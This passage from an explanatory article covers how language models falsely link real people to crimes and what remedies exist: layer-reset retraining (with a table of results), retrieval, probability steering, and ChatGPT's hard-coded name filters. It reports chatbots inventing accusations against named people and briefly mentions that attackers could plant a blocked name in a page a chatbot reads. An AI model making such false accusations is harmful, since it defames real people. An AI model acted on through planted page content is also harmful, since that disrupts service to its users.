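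Their second method, active forgetting, works with ordinary text. Once a model has learned the co-occurrence, it predicts the training text so well that training no longer pushes it to learn anything more. The researchers therefore train it once, reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their earlier state, and train it again on the same text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

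| Model and training | Invented facts, multiple choice | Invented facts, two in a row | Recent facts, two in a row | Wikipedia articles, several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ordinary | 58.2 | 38.8 | 61.3 | 30.9 |
| 8B, only the lowest third trained | 51.2 | 40.5 | 59.6 | 30.1 |
| 8B, active forgetting | 71.3 | 51.2 | 66.2 | 33.0 |
| 70B, ordinary | 42.5 | 35.0 | 77.9 | 37.3 |
| 70B, only the lowest third trained | 41.0 | 36.7 | 74.9 | 34.4 |
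| 70B, active forgetting | 67.3 | 46.2 | 80.1 | 38.6 |

The improvement was large for invented facts and small for Wikipedia articles, the most natural text in the test. Training only the lowest third of the layers didn't help, probably because the model learned the co-occurrence in those layers instead. The division between layers is therefore only a tendency, and a developer couldn't delete false associations by erasing a network's middle layers.

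These are the largest models in any of the training trials, but Zhang and colleagues only fine-tuned them. If a model learned about Keller in pretraining, the only earlier state it can return to is an untrained one. Rewriting articles indirectly is also laborious, and someone must first know the correct relation between the name and the event. A program could turn "Anna Keller is a court reporter" into a puzzle about colours, but it could not do the same with a byline unless it could already identify the name there as the writer's. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the models reasoned with true facts, not how often they made false statements about people.

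### Retrieval and other changes at the time of use

Sentiment penalties during training made text less relevant, and training a model to refuse barely affected associated errors. The most common alternative to retraining is to retrieve documents and supply them with the question. In tests by Hu and colleagues on models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplying full profiles eliminated most errors about scientists. Retrieval also adds true information about a name instead of removing it.

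But those researchers chose the right profiles themselves. Zhang and colleagues point out that retrieval can miss relevant documents or return irrelevant ones. Wang and colleagues found in tests of GPT-3.5 that a model may rely on what it learned in training even when the prompt contains the passage. Corrections after a complaint can also fail, as when Copilot's accusations against Bernklau returned after three days.

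Other methods, such as CoDA, adjust the probabilities of the next word. Merchant and Levy, in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, steer a large model with two small ones, one fine-tuned on information the large model should forget and the other on information it should keep. They developed this method for financial forecasts, as an alternative to retraining. In principle, a developer could fine-tune the first small model on Keller's link with fraud and the second on her career, but would have to know beforehand that the link was false.

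### Blocking a name

The bluntest remedy is to stop a chatbot from writing a name at all. In 2023, ChatGPT stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, part of the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). Like Bernklau, he was connected to the crime, but not in the role the chatbot gave him. TechSpot writes that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements and put a hard-coded filter on his name.

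The filter attracted wide attention in late 2024, when users found that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". The same happened with the names of Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT had earlier invented a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the filter checks the model's output and stops it before it reaches the user.

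According to another article in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. OpenAI removed that block, but the other five names still produced errors in early December 2024. Willison (2024) noted that the problem affected only the ChatGPT apps, not the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models. The filter therefore hid the associations from ChatGPT's users without removing them from the model.

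Blocking a name reliably prevents accusations within the app, and OpenAI has used this method in ChatGPT. But it also blocks every true statement about the person. Users couldn't ask ChatGPT what Hood had done as mayor, or learn that he had exposed the bribery. The block also applies to anyone else with the same name. The news site Ars Technica, cited by Entrepreneur, also warned that attackers could use blocked names to interfere with the chatbot, presumably by placing one in a page it reads.

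After OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer", ChatGPT replied that the name could refer to several people and asked for more detail. Asking for detail doesn't suppress true information, and it might have prevented Bing from merging information about Jeffery Battle and Jeffrey Leon Battle. It would not have helped Bernklau, because he had already given Copilot his home town along with his name.
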